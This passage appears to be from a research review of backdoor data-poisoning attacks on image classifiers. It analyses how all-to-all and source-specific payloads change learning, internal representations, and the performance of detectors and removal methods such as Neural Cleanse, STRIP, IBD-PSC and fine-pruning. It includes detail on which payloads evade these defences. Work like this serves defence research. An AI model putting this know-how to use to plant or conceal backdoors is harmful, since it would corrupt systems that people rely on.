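The score is close to 1 when a class resembles its own group much more than any other, and negative when the reverse is true. Its average over all classes had a correlation of 0.514 with the success rate. With 200 assignments, this correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in success.

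According to Wang and colleagues, a group of similar classes needs a simpler decision boundary. A network can separate animals from vehicles more easily than it can separate cats and trucks from dogs and ships. This is a version of the harder-rule explanation, but recognition errors would produce the same correlation. If cats and dogs share a target, a network that mistakes one for the other still outputs the intended target label.

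With five targets and a poisoning rate of 0.2%, assigning classes to targets at random gave a success rate of 50.7%, while grouping similar classes and assigning them to distant targets gave 73.0%. The networks misclassified only about 8% of clean images, so keeping those errors from lowering the success rate can explain at most part of the 22-point gain.

Group sizes make the two-target result harder to interpret. In Wang and colleagues' example of a good assignment, seven classes share one target and three share the other, so a network that ignored the class and sent every triggered image to the first target would succeed 70% of the time. If assignments that group similar classes also tend to have unequal groups, part of the correlation may reflect how much the square can achieve alone. The reported coefficient doesn't adjust for this. With five targets, the largest group in the corresponding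 example has four classes, so ignoring the class would succeed only 40% of the time and can't explain the 73.0%.

Grouping similar classes under one target may also make better use of scarce poisoned examples. Cats and dogs share features, so if both have the same target, a poisoned cat probably helps the network learn what to do with a poisoned dog. Such a grouping could simplify the rule and also offset some of the effect of splitting the samples.

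All-to-all attacks avoid these complications because each class has its own target, so there are no groups to arrange. Wang and colleagues compared the shift by one with an assignment that sent each class to a distant target. Both attacks had the same average number of poisoned images per label and required the network to recognise every class. The distant targets raised success by an average of 5.8 points on CIFAR-10, and by 5.7 and 6.4 points on two datasets with 100 and 200 classes. But at a poisoning rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-10, the gain was only about two points, roughly the spread between repeated runs.

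Neither recognition errors nor sample splitting predicts this gain, so some all-to-all rules seem easier to learn than others. Wang and colleagues suggest that when the source and target classes are close, their features overlap and interfere with learning. This result compares class-dependent rules only with each other, so it doesn't show that all of them are harder to learn than an all-to-one backdoor.

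A separate test of distance gave weaker evidence. In all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 0.5% poisoning rate, success had a correlation of 0.416 with the distance between sources and targets. Wang and colleagues say this is not statistically significant, but they don't state how many assignments they tried. If they used the common 5% threshold, they tried at most 22, because a correlation of 0.416 would be significant with any more.

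In an experiment on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the effects of how classes were grouped and how targets were chosen depended on the number of targets. At a poisoning rate of 2.5% and with 20 targets, grouping classes at random instead of by similarity lowered attack success by 23.8 percentage points, while choosing the targets at random lowered it by 0.8. With 100 targets, when every group contains a single class, choosing the targets at random lowered it by 7.1 points.

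The number of targets alone therefore doesn't determine how difficult an attack is. In the comparison at a 0.2% poisoning rate, part of the 37-point drop from one target to five came from choosing the groups at random, since a better choice recovered more than half of it.

### Small patches and whole-image triggers

If a backdoor with several targets depends on the image's class, a trigger that hides the class should weaken the backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested this with five targets on CIFAR-10. Triggers that replaced a few pixels, such as a white square, a square of random pixels or marks in the corners, succeeded about 90% of the time. The two triggers that covered the whole image, a faint layer of random noise and a wave pattern, succeeded less than 80% of the time.

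The paper's text gives the poisoning rate for this comparison as 0.1%, which conflicts with its tables. There, the white square with five targets reached 73.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.2% and 87.7% only at 1%. The intended rate was probably 1%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, since a pattern over the whole photograph makes the class features harder to recognise, while a small patch leaves most of them intact. A simpler possibility is that networks learn a faint pattern less easily than a bright patch, whatever the payload. All-to-one attacks can be used to test between these explanations because they don't require the network to recognise the input's class. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, with the corrected labels, a single-target attack at a poisoning rate of 1% reached 83.6% with a blended whole-image trigger and 100% with a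 patch. This gap of about 16 points is within the ten to twenty points expected if the payload made no difference.

If Wang and colleagues' explanation is right, whole-image triggers should lose more attack success with five targets than with one, in the same set-up and at the same poisoning rate. Their comparison covers only five targets. Whole-image triggers also don't always prevent the network from recognising the class. On CIFAR-10, the attack success of WaNet's warp came within about a percentage point of clean accuracy, although its attacker controlled training and used triggered images 10% of the time.

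### The control that is missing

The missing control is the attack proposed earlier, with ten different triggers that each have their own target. Wang and colleagues trained networks on a similar attack, in which each patch intensity had its own target, with two, five, eight and ten targets at a poisoning rate of 5%. But they were comparing resistance to a defence, and their table gives success rates only after the defence had altered the networks. The poisoning rate was also too high to be informative, because recognition errors explain most of the loss at 5%. A similar comparison at 0.2%, without a defence, would address the part of the gap that is still unexplained.

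Such a control would also make the triggers harder for the network to detect, since it would have only ten examples of each trigger instead of 100 examples of one. If the all-to-all attack still did worse on images whose class the network can recognise, neither detection nor sample splitting could be responsible. If the two attacks did equally well, the harder rule might still be lowering the all-to-all attack's success rate, with easier detection making up for it.

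A simpler test could use Yang and colleagues' set-up, in which about 50 poisoned images were enough for an all-to-one attack to succeed almost every time. An all-to-all attack with a poisoning rate of 1% would also give each label 50 images, so splitting the poisoned images among the labels should barely reduce its success rate. If that rate still fell well below clean accuracy, the likely reason would be that the model has to combine the trigger with the input's class.

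Attacks with a single target don't split poisoned examples between labels, but the available comparison is ambiguous. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) reports that on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 assigned the target label to 58% of triggered images when the attack had one source class and 97% when it had many. For NASNet, the figures were 27% and 73%. These gaps would support the harder-rule explanation if both attacks used the same number of poisoned images. If the attacker instead poisoned a fixed share of each source class, the attack with many sources would have used several times as many poisoned images. Tang and colleagues' road-sign backdoor worked almost every time on its single source class, so having one source doesn't by itself make an attack unreliable.

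## Measurements of training speed and internal representations

Attack success rates are measured on finished networks. Loss curves recorded during training help show when a network learns a backdoor, while activations and gradients help show how it processes triggered images. Researchers have often taken these additional measurements for backdoors with one target label, but seldom for source-specific or all-to-all backdoors.

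### Loss on poisoned and clean images

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 under nine different attacks, each with a 10% poisoning rate, and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean images separately. Under every attack, the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean images in the first few epochs. In six of the nine, the poisoned loss was almost zero after two epochs. It fell faster for attacks with higher success rates, and faster at a 10% poisoning rate than at 5% or 1%.

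According to Li and colleagues, an attacker can hardly avoid using a trigger that networks learn quickly, because one learned slowly would either fail or need much more poisoned data. But all nine attacks had a single target label. Only feature collision, one of the slower attacks, had a single source class. It is a poor test of source-specific payloads, though, because it leaves the poisoned images correctly labelled, which could itself slow learning.

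The losses of poisoned and clean images also overlap a lot, which average curves don't show. After 20 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, poisoned images made up only 26% of the lowest-loss 1% of images, compared with 10% of the whole training set.

Wang and colleagues plotted the same two curves for different numbers of target labels. The loss on poisoned images fell rapidly only when there was one target. This advantage faded as they added targets, and with ten, the loss was higher on poisoned images than on clean ones.

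The lowest loss a network can reach by detecting only the trigger explains most of this. The loss on an image is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the image's label. A network that guesses uniformly among ten labels gives each a probability of 10%, for a loss of ln 10, or 2.30. Suppose the network first learns to detect the white square. With one target label, it can then bring the loss on every triggered image close to 0. With two targets that cover five classes each, it can do no better than give each target 50%, for a loss of 0.69. With five targets that cover two classes each, the lowest possible loss is 1.61, and with ten targets it is 2.30, no better than guessing.

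To reach a lower loss, the network needs some information about the input's class. Suppose it can tell animals from vehicles, but not one animal or vehicle class from another. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, so the lowest average loss it can reach on clean images is 1.63. The minimum is the same on triggered images under the all-to-all payload, because a triggered animal also has six possible labels and a triggered vehicle has four. The shift by one gives every class its own label, so any uncertainty about the class becomes equal uncertainty about the label. Unless it memorises individual training images, a network can't learn the all-to-all rule well until it has the class features that the rule uses.

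This limit explains why the poisoned loss no longer falls first, but not why it rises above the clean loss. It rises because learning to classify clean images at first increases the loss on poisoned ones. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a network that recognises all ten classes but ignores the square does best by giving a picture of a cat a 95% probability of "cat" and a 5% probability of "deer", the label of a triggered cat. Its loss is then 0.05 on clean cats and 3.00 on triggered ones, which is worse than the 2.30 it started with. The poisoned loss falls only when the network begins to treat cats with the square differently from cats without it.

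A network can learn a backdoor with one target class long before it can recognise the classes. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 71% after ten epochs, but its patch trigger already worked on 100% of images. When they replaced ReLU with Softplus, a smooth version of it, clean accuracy after ten epochs was only 22%, but the trigger worked on 99% of images. An all-to-all backdoor could not have succeeded this often so early, because its success rate can't rise far above the network's accuracy.

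Splitting the poisoned images among ten targets could also delay the fall in poisoned loss. If Wang and colleagues used the same 5% poisoning rate here as in their main comparison of defences, each target had about 250 poisoned images, and Li and colleagues' curves show that models learn a backdoor more slowly when less of the data is poisoned. A one-target attack with 250 poisoned images, a rate of 0.5%, would show how much of the delay comes from having fewer images per target. If its loss still fell before the clean loss, the need for class features would be the better explanation. Li and colleagues plotted no rate below 1%.

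### Plots of triggered and normal images

Tang and colleagues compared the representations of triggered road signs from classes 3 and 5 with those of genuine signs from class 0, the target class of a backdoor that worked on signs from any class. In an unpoisoned network, the three groups were easy to tell apart. In the backdoored network, the two triggered groups partly merged but stayed separate from the genuine class 0 signs. Tang and colleagues conclude that the trigger largely determines the representation of a triggered image, whatever else the image shows.

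Two images can have the same label and still have very different representations, because the label depends only on which logit is highest. If the square adds 15 to the truck logit, a cat image with the square has a logit of 10 for "cat" and 15 for "truck", while a real truck image has 0 for "cat" and 10 for "truck". The model labels both as trucks, but the triggered image still contains the evidence for a cat.

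When a source-specific backdoor was trained with cover samples, the representations of triggered images mixed with those of normal images from the target class. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the network relying on both the sign in the image and the trigger, so that the trigger no longer dominates the representation. The mixing doesn't prove that the network formed a conjunction of the two, because a fixed shift that suppressed the source logit would also remove the evidence for the source class and bring the two groups closer together.

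The plots are also stronger evidence of separation than of mixing. A representation can have hundreds of dimensions, and Tang and colleagues plot only the first two principal components, the directions along which the points vary most. Groups that are apart in the plot are also apart in the full representation, but groups that overlap in the plot may still be far apart in a direction that isn't shown.

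Suppose two groups of equal size lie 4 units apart along one direction, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold halfway between them would separate them almost perfectly, and the total variance along that direction is 4.25. But if lighting and pose each produce a variance of 9 in other directions, a plot of the two directions with the most variance will show lighting and pose, and the two groups will overlap. Tang and colleagues' detector, which uses statistics from all the classes, could still find the source-specific attack, so the mixed groups can't have been identical.

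Zhang and colleagues saw a similar overlap on CIFAR-10 when they restricted a warping trigger to one source class. They also saw it with an unrestricted backdoor when they trained the network to keep its activations close to those of an unpoisoned network. An attacker who controls training can therefore hide triggered images among normal ones without making the label depend on the input's class. Overlap is expected from a class-dependent backdoor, but it also has other causes.

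### Orthogonality and linearity

Zhang and colleagues' two main measures concern how separately a network handles the backdoor and its ordinary task. The first, orthogonality, is an angle between gradients. They take a batch of 1,024 clean images and a batch of triggered ones, and compute the average gradient of the loss for each batch across all the network's weights. If g_c is the gradient for the clean batch and g_b the gradient for the triggered batch, the angle is

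θ = arccos( g_b · g_c / (‖g_b‖ ‖g_c‖) )

A small training step along the clean gradient changes the loss on triggered images in proportion to cos θ. At 90 degrees, the step has no effect on the backdoor to a first approximation. At smaller angles, it lowers both losses because the two tasks require some of the same changes to the weights. Angles in deep networks rarely reach 90 degrees, and Zhang and colleagues treat angles of about 70 degrees as orthogonal.

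For a BadNets-style patch with one target, the angle was 72.4 degrees after ten epochs and 78.8 after a hundred, compared with 42.3 in an unpoisoned network. Near-orthogonality implies that later training on clean images should leave the backdoor intact. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a network on poisoned data for ten epochs and then on clean data alone for another hundred. Its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and the trigger still worked every time. They didn't repeat the test with an all-to-all payload, which might hold up less well because it depends on class features that clean training keeps changing.

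To measure linearity, Zhang and colleagues first look for the neurons that respond most to the trigger. They rank the neurons in each layer on triggered images using Shapley values, which divide credit for a result among the parts that contributed to it, and keep the top 3%. They then add random noise to the inputs of this sub-network, record how much the inputs and outputs of each layer change, and fit a linear regression of the output changes on the input changes. The score is the regression's R², the share of the variation in the output changes that a straight-line relationship explains. The patch backdoor scored 0.99 at both ten and a hundred epochs, and an unpoisoned network scored 0.47 after a hundred.

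A high score results partly from the method itself. A ReLU unit behaves linearly as long as its input stays above zero, and the procedure picks out units with large activations, which a little noise won't switch off. The unpoisoned network's low score suggests that this is not the whole explanation. This linearity is also different from an additive trigger effect. It describes how a few neurons respond to noise, whereas an additive trigger would change the logits by the same amount on a cat as on a ship.

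### What changes when only one class is a source

Zhang and colleagues hypothesized, in the seventh of their paper's ten hypotheses, that source-specific backdoors, which they call label-specific, would score lower on both measures. They reasoned that ordinary features of the source class become part of the trigger, so the backdoor and normal classification use overlapping sets of neurons.

The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with three source-target pairs: aeroplanes to automobiles, cats to frogs, and horses to trucks. To protect the other classes, they used training against false triggers, which is much like using cover samples. The backdoors worked on 89% to 96% of source images and on at most 3.6% of images from other classes. The table compares them with one-target backdoors that used the same kinds of trigger at a 10% poisoning rate.

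| Trigger | Angle, one target | Angle, source-specific | Linearity, one target | Linearity, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 79.0° | 46.9–50.3° | 0.99 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Blended pattern | 72.8° | 50.0–52.2° | 0.99 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Warp | 59.8° | 50.0–53.3° | 0.93 | 0.82–0.89 |

All nine source-specific angles are close to 50 degrees, regardless of the trigger. For the patch, the cosine rises from 0.19 to about 0.66. This means that a small step along the clean gradient now lowers the backdoor's loss by about 66% as much as a step of the same length along the backdoor's own gradient, up from 19%. This increase is expected if the backdoor uses the network's ordinary class features, because it should then share more of its training with the clean task.

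The slightly lower success rate of the source-specific backdoors seems unlikely to account for the drop in angle, although the failures could have affected the gradients. With 1% poison, a one-target warp worked on 94.8% of images and had an angle of 61.4 degrees, while the warp from aeroplanes to automobiles worked on 96.5% and had an angle of 53.3 degrees. Training against false triggers doesn't by itself lower the angle to 50 degrees either. When Zhang and colleagues taught one-target networks to ignore patches with random patterns, the angle stayed near 72 degrees.

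Batch composition is harder to rule out. If the triggered batch for a cats-only backdoor contains only cats, its gradient might differ from that of a mixed batch even in a network that treats the trigger as a standalone feature. Measuring the one-target network on triggered cats alone would settle this.

Cats were the hardest source class with all three triggers. Success fell to between 89% and 92%, and false triggers were more common than for aeroplanes or horses. Networks often confuse CIFAR-10's cats with its other animals, so recognition errors probably explain this better than the rule does.

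The evidence on linearity is weaker. Linearity fell by about 0.1 with the blended pattern and somewhat less with the warp, and it barely changed with the patch. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as "conditional linearity", meaning that the network responds linearly to the trigger only on images from the source class. The conjunction unit u_c from the earlier construction behaves this way, since its output rises with the trigger signal T on images of class c and stays at zero on all others.

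A direct test would score source and non-source images separately, or compare how steeply the logits respond to the trigger in each group. An additive effect would produce the same slope in both groups. Zhang and colleagues report only one linearity score per network, so conditional linearity is their interpretation rather than a measured result. They did not test any all-to-all networks.

The composite attack, which had one target, scored even lower than the source-specific backdoors, with an angle of 43 degrees and a linearity of 0.68. Its trigger is a combination of ordinary features that appear together in an image. The scores therefore seem to reflect how much a backdoor relies on features that the clean task also uses. A class-dependent payload encourages this reliance, but it can also arise in other ways.

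### Where the trigger meets the class

Gu and colleagues examined the first layer of their all-to-all digit networks and found that some of the filters appeared to be devoted to recognising the trigger, even though an all-to-all network has to combine the trigger with the input's class. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image, and it responds wherever the pixels match its pattern.

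This doesn't conflict with the cycle argument, which is about how the network uses the trigger, not how it detects it. A first-layer filter covers only a few pixels, so it can detect a bright spot in the corner but not the shape of the digit. The filters that detect the trigger could therefore look the same under any payload. The unit u_c also starts with a separate trigger signal, T, and then combines it with the class.

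The signals from the trigger and the digit most likely combine in the digit network's last hidden layer. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so it can't make the trigger's effect depend on the digit. The network's success rate rules out a fixed addition, so the signals must combine before the output layer. Units in the last hidden layer can draw on the whole image, while those in the second convolutional layer receive only part of it, perhaps the trigger and some nearby strokes. Nobody seems to have checked this explanation by altering the hidden layer's units.

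The trigger signal can also stay separate until late in a network. In the same paper's traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that activated only when the trigger was present.

More recent work intervenes on the signal instead of only observing it. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied networks that cut an image into square patches and pass a vector for each patch, called a token, through a stack of 12 blocks. An extra token, written [CLS], gathers information from the rest, and the classifier reads the label from it. The researchers ran images through each layer with and without the trigger, and averaged the difference:

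d = average of (activations with the trigger − activations without it)

The researchers tested this "backdoor direction" by adding it to the activations of clean images, which should act like the trigger, and subtracting it from the activations of triggered images, which should cancel the trigger. They could also edit the weights so that no layer could add anything along the direction. If d̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, each relevant weight matrix W becomes W − d̂d̂ᵀW.

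In nearly all of the 33 networks whose triggers worked at least 90% of the time, one direction was enough to carry the backdoor. Adding that direction to all the tokens sent 93.7% of clean images to the target label, and subtracting it restored the original label of 53.8% of triggered images. Editing the weights cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7% and lowered clean accuracy by less than a percentage point. The one clear failure was a blended trigger on CIFAR-100.

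After the weights had changed, 64.7% of triggered images received their correct labels, compared with 2.1% before. In most triggered images, the trigger had evidently overridden the class information without erasing it. Karayalçin and colleagues found a similar result with adversarial perturbations. When they optimised small changes to triggered CIFAR-100 images to produce any other label, roughly 20% to 50% of the images returned to their original class, out of 100 possible classes. This information would be necessary for an all-to-all backdoor but not for a one-target backdoor.

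The experiments also suggest at which layers the trigger signal reaches [CLS]. With a fixed patch trigger, adding the direction to all tokens worked from the earliest layers, but adding it to [CLS] alone had little effect until later, when the effect appeared over two or three layers. Warps and other faint triggers that cover the image reached [CLS] earlier than patch triggers did, probably because every part of the image contains some evidence of them. In a smaller transformer with a patch trigger, steering through [CLS] worked only in the last few layers.

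Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found a similar direction in convolutional networks. They multiplied the average shift that the trigger causes in the representation by the last layer's weights to measure its effect on the logits. The shift greatly raised the target's logit and hardly changed the others. This is the simplest additive solution for an all-to-one payload, with one large b_t and the other b_k near 0.

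They then moved the representations of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along this direction, without adding a trigger to the images. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 0.6 of the trigger's usual distance, and to almost 100% at the full distance. This probability varied most between images in the middle of the range. The additive model predicts this, because an image whose true label has a larger lead over the target needs a larger push.

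This shows that the trigger can work without any contribution from the image's class, but it tells us less about what is special to a backdoor. Even in an unpoisoned network, moving a representation far enough towards the average truck representation will produce the label "truck". Comparing the trigger's shift with that ordinary shift would show whether the trigger's is unusually short or effective.

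Abad and colleagues also searched for alternative triggers, patterns that look different from the original but push the representation in the same direction. They optimised one for each image, and on a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor these reached the target 99.8% of the time. An ordinary adversarial attack that ignored the backdoor direction reached it 99.9% of the time under the same limit on pixel changes, so the success rate alone is weak evidence about whether the two kinds of pattern share a mechanism. The alternative triggers still worked on 74% to 87% of CIFAR-10 images after a repair method had cut the original trigger's success to between 8% and 21%. This is consistent with the network having learned a direction and not just a particular patch. But adversarial patterns also work on networks that never had a backdoor, which may account for much of the success.

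Both of these 2026 papers used a single target label, and neither tested a source-specific or all-to-all backdoor. Their method would need to change before it could test either kind. Suppose that in the last layer an all-to-all trigger moves each class's representation to where the next class's normally lies, so that cats move to deer, deer to dogs, and so on, with trucks moving to aeroplanes. The ten shifts form a closed loop and average to zero, so averaging over all images would find no backdoor direction even though the trigger worked perfectly.

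The remedy is to average the shift within each class and compare the averages. A fixed addition moves every class the same way, so any two average shifts have a cosine of 1. If the class means are spread out symmetrically, as in neural collapse, a one-target trigger that moves every class exactly onto the target gives a cosine of 0.5 for any two source classes. With the same symmetry, the all-to-all payload gives −0.5 for consecutive classes, such as cats and deer, and 0 for all other pairs.

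Repeating this comparison at every layer would help locate where the two signals combine. In early layers, an all-to-all trigger could shift every class in a similar direction, because the network has detected the trigger but not yet combined it with the class. Adding that shared direction to the representations of clean images should then turn cats into deer and ships into trucks. In later layers, the shifts should begin to differ by class. For a source-specific backdoor, the same measurement would distinguish between two accounts that success rates do not separate. An additive trigger would shift the last-layer representations of cats and ships equally, while a conjunction of "cat" and the square would shift those of cats and leave those of ships nearly unchanged.

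## What backdoor detectors register for each payload

Most backdoor detectors look for one consequence of a standalone trigger feature, such as a small pattern that overrides every image or a set of neurons that only the trigger activates. Several groups have tested them on source-specific and all-to-X backdoors, where the label also depends on the image's class. The results suggest which of these consequences remain, but the evidence is indirect because a detector can miss a backdoor for reasons unrelated to the payload. Guo and colleagues note that each defence usually works well only when the attack fits its designers' specific assumptions.

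### The smallest pattern that changes every image

Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019, takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network give that label to every image. If the label is the target of an all-to-one backdoor, the attacker's white square already does this, so the search can find something equally small. For any other label it has to find a universal adversarial perturbation, which is usually larger. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, explain how the detector then decides whether the smallest pattern is an outlier:

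anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the sizes from their median. An index above 2 suggests a backdoor. Suppose the patterns for ten labels have sizes 20, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 90, 95, 100 and 105, and the target's is the smallest. The median is 87.5 and the MAD is 10, so the target's index is 67.5/14.8, or 4.6. If the target's pattern had size 65 instead, its index would be only 1.5, and the detector would classify the network as clean even though the target still had the smallest pattern.

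A source-specific payload increases the size of the target's pattern, because the square turns only cats into trucks and a pattern that turns every image into a truck needs more than the square. The square may still help a little. In the additive solution it raises the truck logit by 5 on every image, which is half the increase needed to match the ship logit on a ship image, whereas in a pure conjunction it would add nothing on ships. Under an all-to-all payload, the square turns only cats into deer, so it is almost useless in a pattern that must turn every image into a deer.

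Tang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 1,376 road-sign networks with source-specific backdoors, covering all 43 possible targets with 32 triggers for each. The poison was 800 attack images from one class and 400 cover samples from two others. Neural Cleanse flagged 89 of the 1,376 target labels (6.5%) and 3,096 of the 57,792 other labels (5.4%), so being the target made almost no difference to whether a label was flagged.

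A further test of five networks suggests that Neural Cleanse's signal depends on how widely the trigger works. As the share of all triggered images classified as the target rose, the pattern Neural Cleanse recovered got smaller, and the pattern stood out once that share reached 50%. The detector should therefore catch the road-sign backdoor that had one source class and no cover samples, because its trigger worked on 54.6% of all signs. For detection, the attacker's choice of source class matters less than whether the network has confined the trigger to that class.

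Zhang and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse images from the source class only, so the attacker's trigger was again enough to change the label. The index was between 2.3 and 2.8 for eight of their nine source-specific backdoors, above the detection threshold of 2, and 1.94 for the other. One-target backdoors with the same triggers and a 10% poisoning rate scored higher, between 4.8 and 6.1. Part of this difference may have little to do with the backdoor, because moving one class to a new label probably takes a smaller pattern than moving nine, even in a clean network. The patterns for labels the attacker didn't target would therefore shrink too. A defender who doesn't know the source class would also have to search every source-target pair, which means 1,806 searches for 43 classes.

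In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the target's pattern was unusually small only when there was one target. With more targets, all ten labels had patterns of similar size. Class dependence is one reason to expect this. Another is that the outlier test assumes most labels aren't targets. If ten separate triggers each produced their own label, all ten patterns could be small and none would stand out. The two-target result is more informative, because eight non-target labels remain for comparison and the square alone can't send every class to either target.

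Neural Cleanse also misses some ordinary all-to-one backdoors. Qiu and colleagues trained a clean and a backdoored network for each of eight combinations of architecture and dataset, using small patches that worked more than 99% of the time. Neural Cleanse told the two networks apart in one combination, flagged both in two, and flagged neither in five. The gap between clean and backdoored networks tended to narrow as the networks got deeper. With two classes, the anomaly index is always 0.67, because both trigger sizes are equally far from their median. A miss is therefore weak evidence about the payload unless an all-to-one backdoor is tested on the same kind of network.

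### Blended images, pasted triggers and clusters

Tang and colleagues made that comparison for several detectors. One of them, STRIP, blends an input image with each of several other images and measures the entropy of the network's predictions, −Σ p log p, which is low when the network assigns most of the probability to one class. A trigger that overrides any image should keep the prediction the same in every blend.

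A source-specific trigger is less stable under blending, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that blending a cat with a ship averages their logits, giving 5 for each and 0 for "truck", and that the square survives. An all-to-one trigger that adds 11 to "truck" still produces "truck" with over 99% probability. A source-specific trigger that adds −10 to "cat" and 5 to "truck" leaves "ship" and "truck" tied at 5. A conjunction would also weaken, because only half of the cat remains. STRIP should therefore lose some of its signal whichever way the network restricts the trigger to cats, so its failures can't be used to identify the mechanism.

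SentiNet finds the part of an image that matters most to the prediction, pastes it onto other images and counts how many change label. This roughly measures the false-trigger rate, which cover samples have already lowered. Activation clustering splits the representations of each label's training images into two groups and checks how cleanly they separate. Triggered images form a distinct group under an all-to-one payload, but they overlap with the target class's normal images in the plots for source-specific backdoors.

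To compare the detectors, Tang and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it caught 95% of the backdoored cases, then measured how often it raised a false alarm:

| Detector | Road signs, all-to-one | Road signs, source-specific | CIFAR-10, all-to-one | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| STRIP | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| SentiNet | 0.1% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
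| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |

Neural Cleanse and activation clustering flag labels, while STRIP and SentiNet flag individual images, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But random guessing would give a 95% false alarm rate at this setting. Neural Cleanse did no better than chance on road signs and little better on CIFAR-10. The other three still did somewhat better than chance, and STRIP and activation clustering did considerably better on CIFAR-10.

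Tang and colleagues think STRIP did better on CIFAR-10 because it has only ten classes, so a randomly chosen image to blend in is more likely to come from the source class. To test this, they blended in only images from that class. False alarms fell from 75.4% to 54.2% on road signs and from 21.6% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10. The networks and triggers were the same, so the improvement is fairly direct evidence that source-class content helps the trigger work. They attribute the remaining false alarms to blending, which damages the source features even when both images show the same class.

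### Amplified networks and the separate-trigger control

IBD-PSC, a detector from 2024, alters the network instead of the image. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations by learned amounts. The detector multiplies those amounts in more and more layers and checks whether the prediction changes. Predictions on clean images soon change, while images with an all-to-one trigger keep getting the target label.

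Wang and colleagues amplified more and more of a model's layers and found that its predictions on triggered inputs stayed stable only when the backdoor had one target. With several targets, the share of these inputs that received the attacker's label fell quickly. The researchers attribute this to weaker overfitting to the trigger. Damage to the model's ability to recognize the input's class would also lower the share, as it did in Nguyen and Tran's blurring test.

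To separate the effect of class dependence from the effect of having many targets, they compared two attacks with the same number of targets. In one, all targets shared a single trigger. In the other, each target had its own trigger, a patch of a particular intensity, so the trigger alone could determine the label. Both attacks used a ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and a 5% poisoning rate. The defence used IBD-PSC to pick out the most suspicious 1% of training images, and the researchers then trained the network to unlearn them. The table gives the attack success that remained, with standard deviations for the shared trigger:

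| Targets | One shared trigger | A separate trigger for each target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9% ± 8.6 | below 40% |
| 5 | 43.0% ± 35.6 | below 40% |
| 8 | 51.6% ± 34.0 | below 40% |
| 10 | 72.5% ± 9.1 | below 40% |

With ten targets, the defence cut the separate-trigger attack's success rate to below 40%, but left the shared-trigger attack's at 72.5%, not far below the 86.7% that such an attack achieved without a defence. If having many targets were enough to defeat the defence, it should have failed against both attacks. This is the best evidence from any detector that the shared trigger's dependence on class matters, and not just the number of targets.

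However, only the ten-target result is clear. With five and eight targets, the standard deviations are about 35 points, so the defence worked far better in some runs than in others. If these averages come from five runs, like Wang and colleagues' other results, their standard errors are about 15 points, and neither average is distinguishable from 40%. With two targets, the defence nearly eliminated the shared-trigger backdoor, even though the backdoor's target label also depended on the input's class. Class dependence therefore doesn't always defeat this defence, and the number of groups the network must distinguish seems to matter too.

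The control has two other weaknesses. The comparison doesn't include the separate-trigger attack's success rate before the defence. Ten intensities of one patch may be hard for a network to tell apart, so that attack could have started well below 86.7%. The patches also resemble one another, so unlearning one may have weakened the rest. Testing ten differently shaped triggers before and after the defence would address both problems.

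### Removing neurons and unlearning images

Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, since these may serve only the backdoor, and then retrains the network to recover its accuracy. Neurons that detect only the trigger are easy to prune this way. Wang and colleagues argue that pruning fails against backdoors with several target classes because the network must first recognise the triggered image's class, much as it does for a clean image.

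Class dependence protects a backdoor from pruning only if the network carries the trigger signal through neurons that clean images also activate. The conjunction units in the earlier construction output zero on every clean image, so pruning would remove them and the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also found filters in an all-to-all network that appeared dedicated to the trigger.

After fine-pruning, Zhang and colleagues' one-target backdoors, trained at a 10% poisoning rate, worked on 1% to 4% of images, while the source-specific ones still worked on 6% to 50%. The 50% came from a patch that made the model classify cats as frogs and had worked on 92% of cats before pruning. For the other two pairs of classes, pruning removed most of the same patch's effect, reducing its success rate to 7% and 9%.

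Detectors that look for individual backdoor neurons give conflicting results. ABS searches for neurons that can push the prediction to one label. Tang and colleagues ran it on 320 source-specific and 320 clean CIFAR-10 networks. When set to catch 95% of the backdoors, it falsely flagged 64.3% of the clean networks. Yet all nine of Zhang and colleagues' source-specific networks scored above its usual detection threshold. Qiu and colleagues found that ABS could also miss an ordinary one-target backdoor whose attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time, so its reliability evidently depends on more than the payload.

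Wang and colleagues tested several removal methods at low poisoning rates. This table shows the attack success that remained for shared-trigger attacks with two and ten targets, using random assignments for two and the usual shift by one for ten:

| Defence | 2 targets, 0.2% poison | 10 targets, 0.2% poison | 2 targets, 0.6% poison | 10 targets, 0.6% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 34.8% ± 31.5 | 40.9% ± 5.3 | 30.3% ± 29.9 | 68.1% ± 10.8 |
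| IBD-PSC | 26.0% ± 12.1 | 35.0% ± 10.7 | 17.1% ± 12.6 | 63.9% ± 1.6 |
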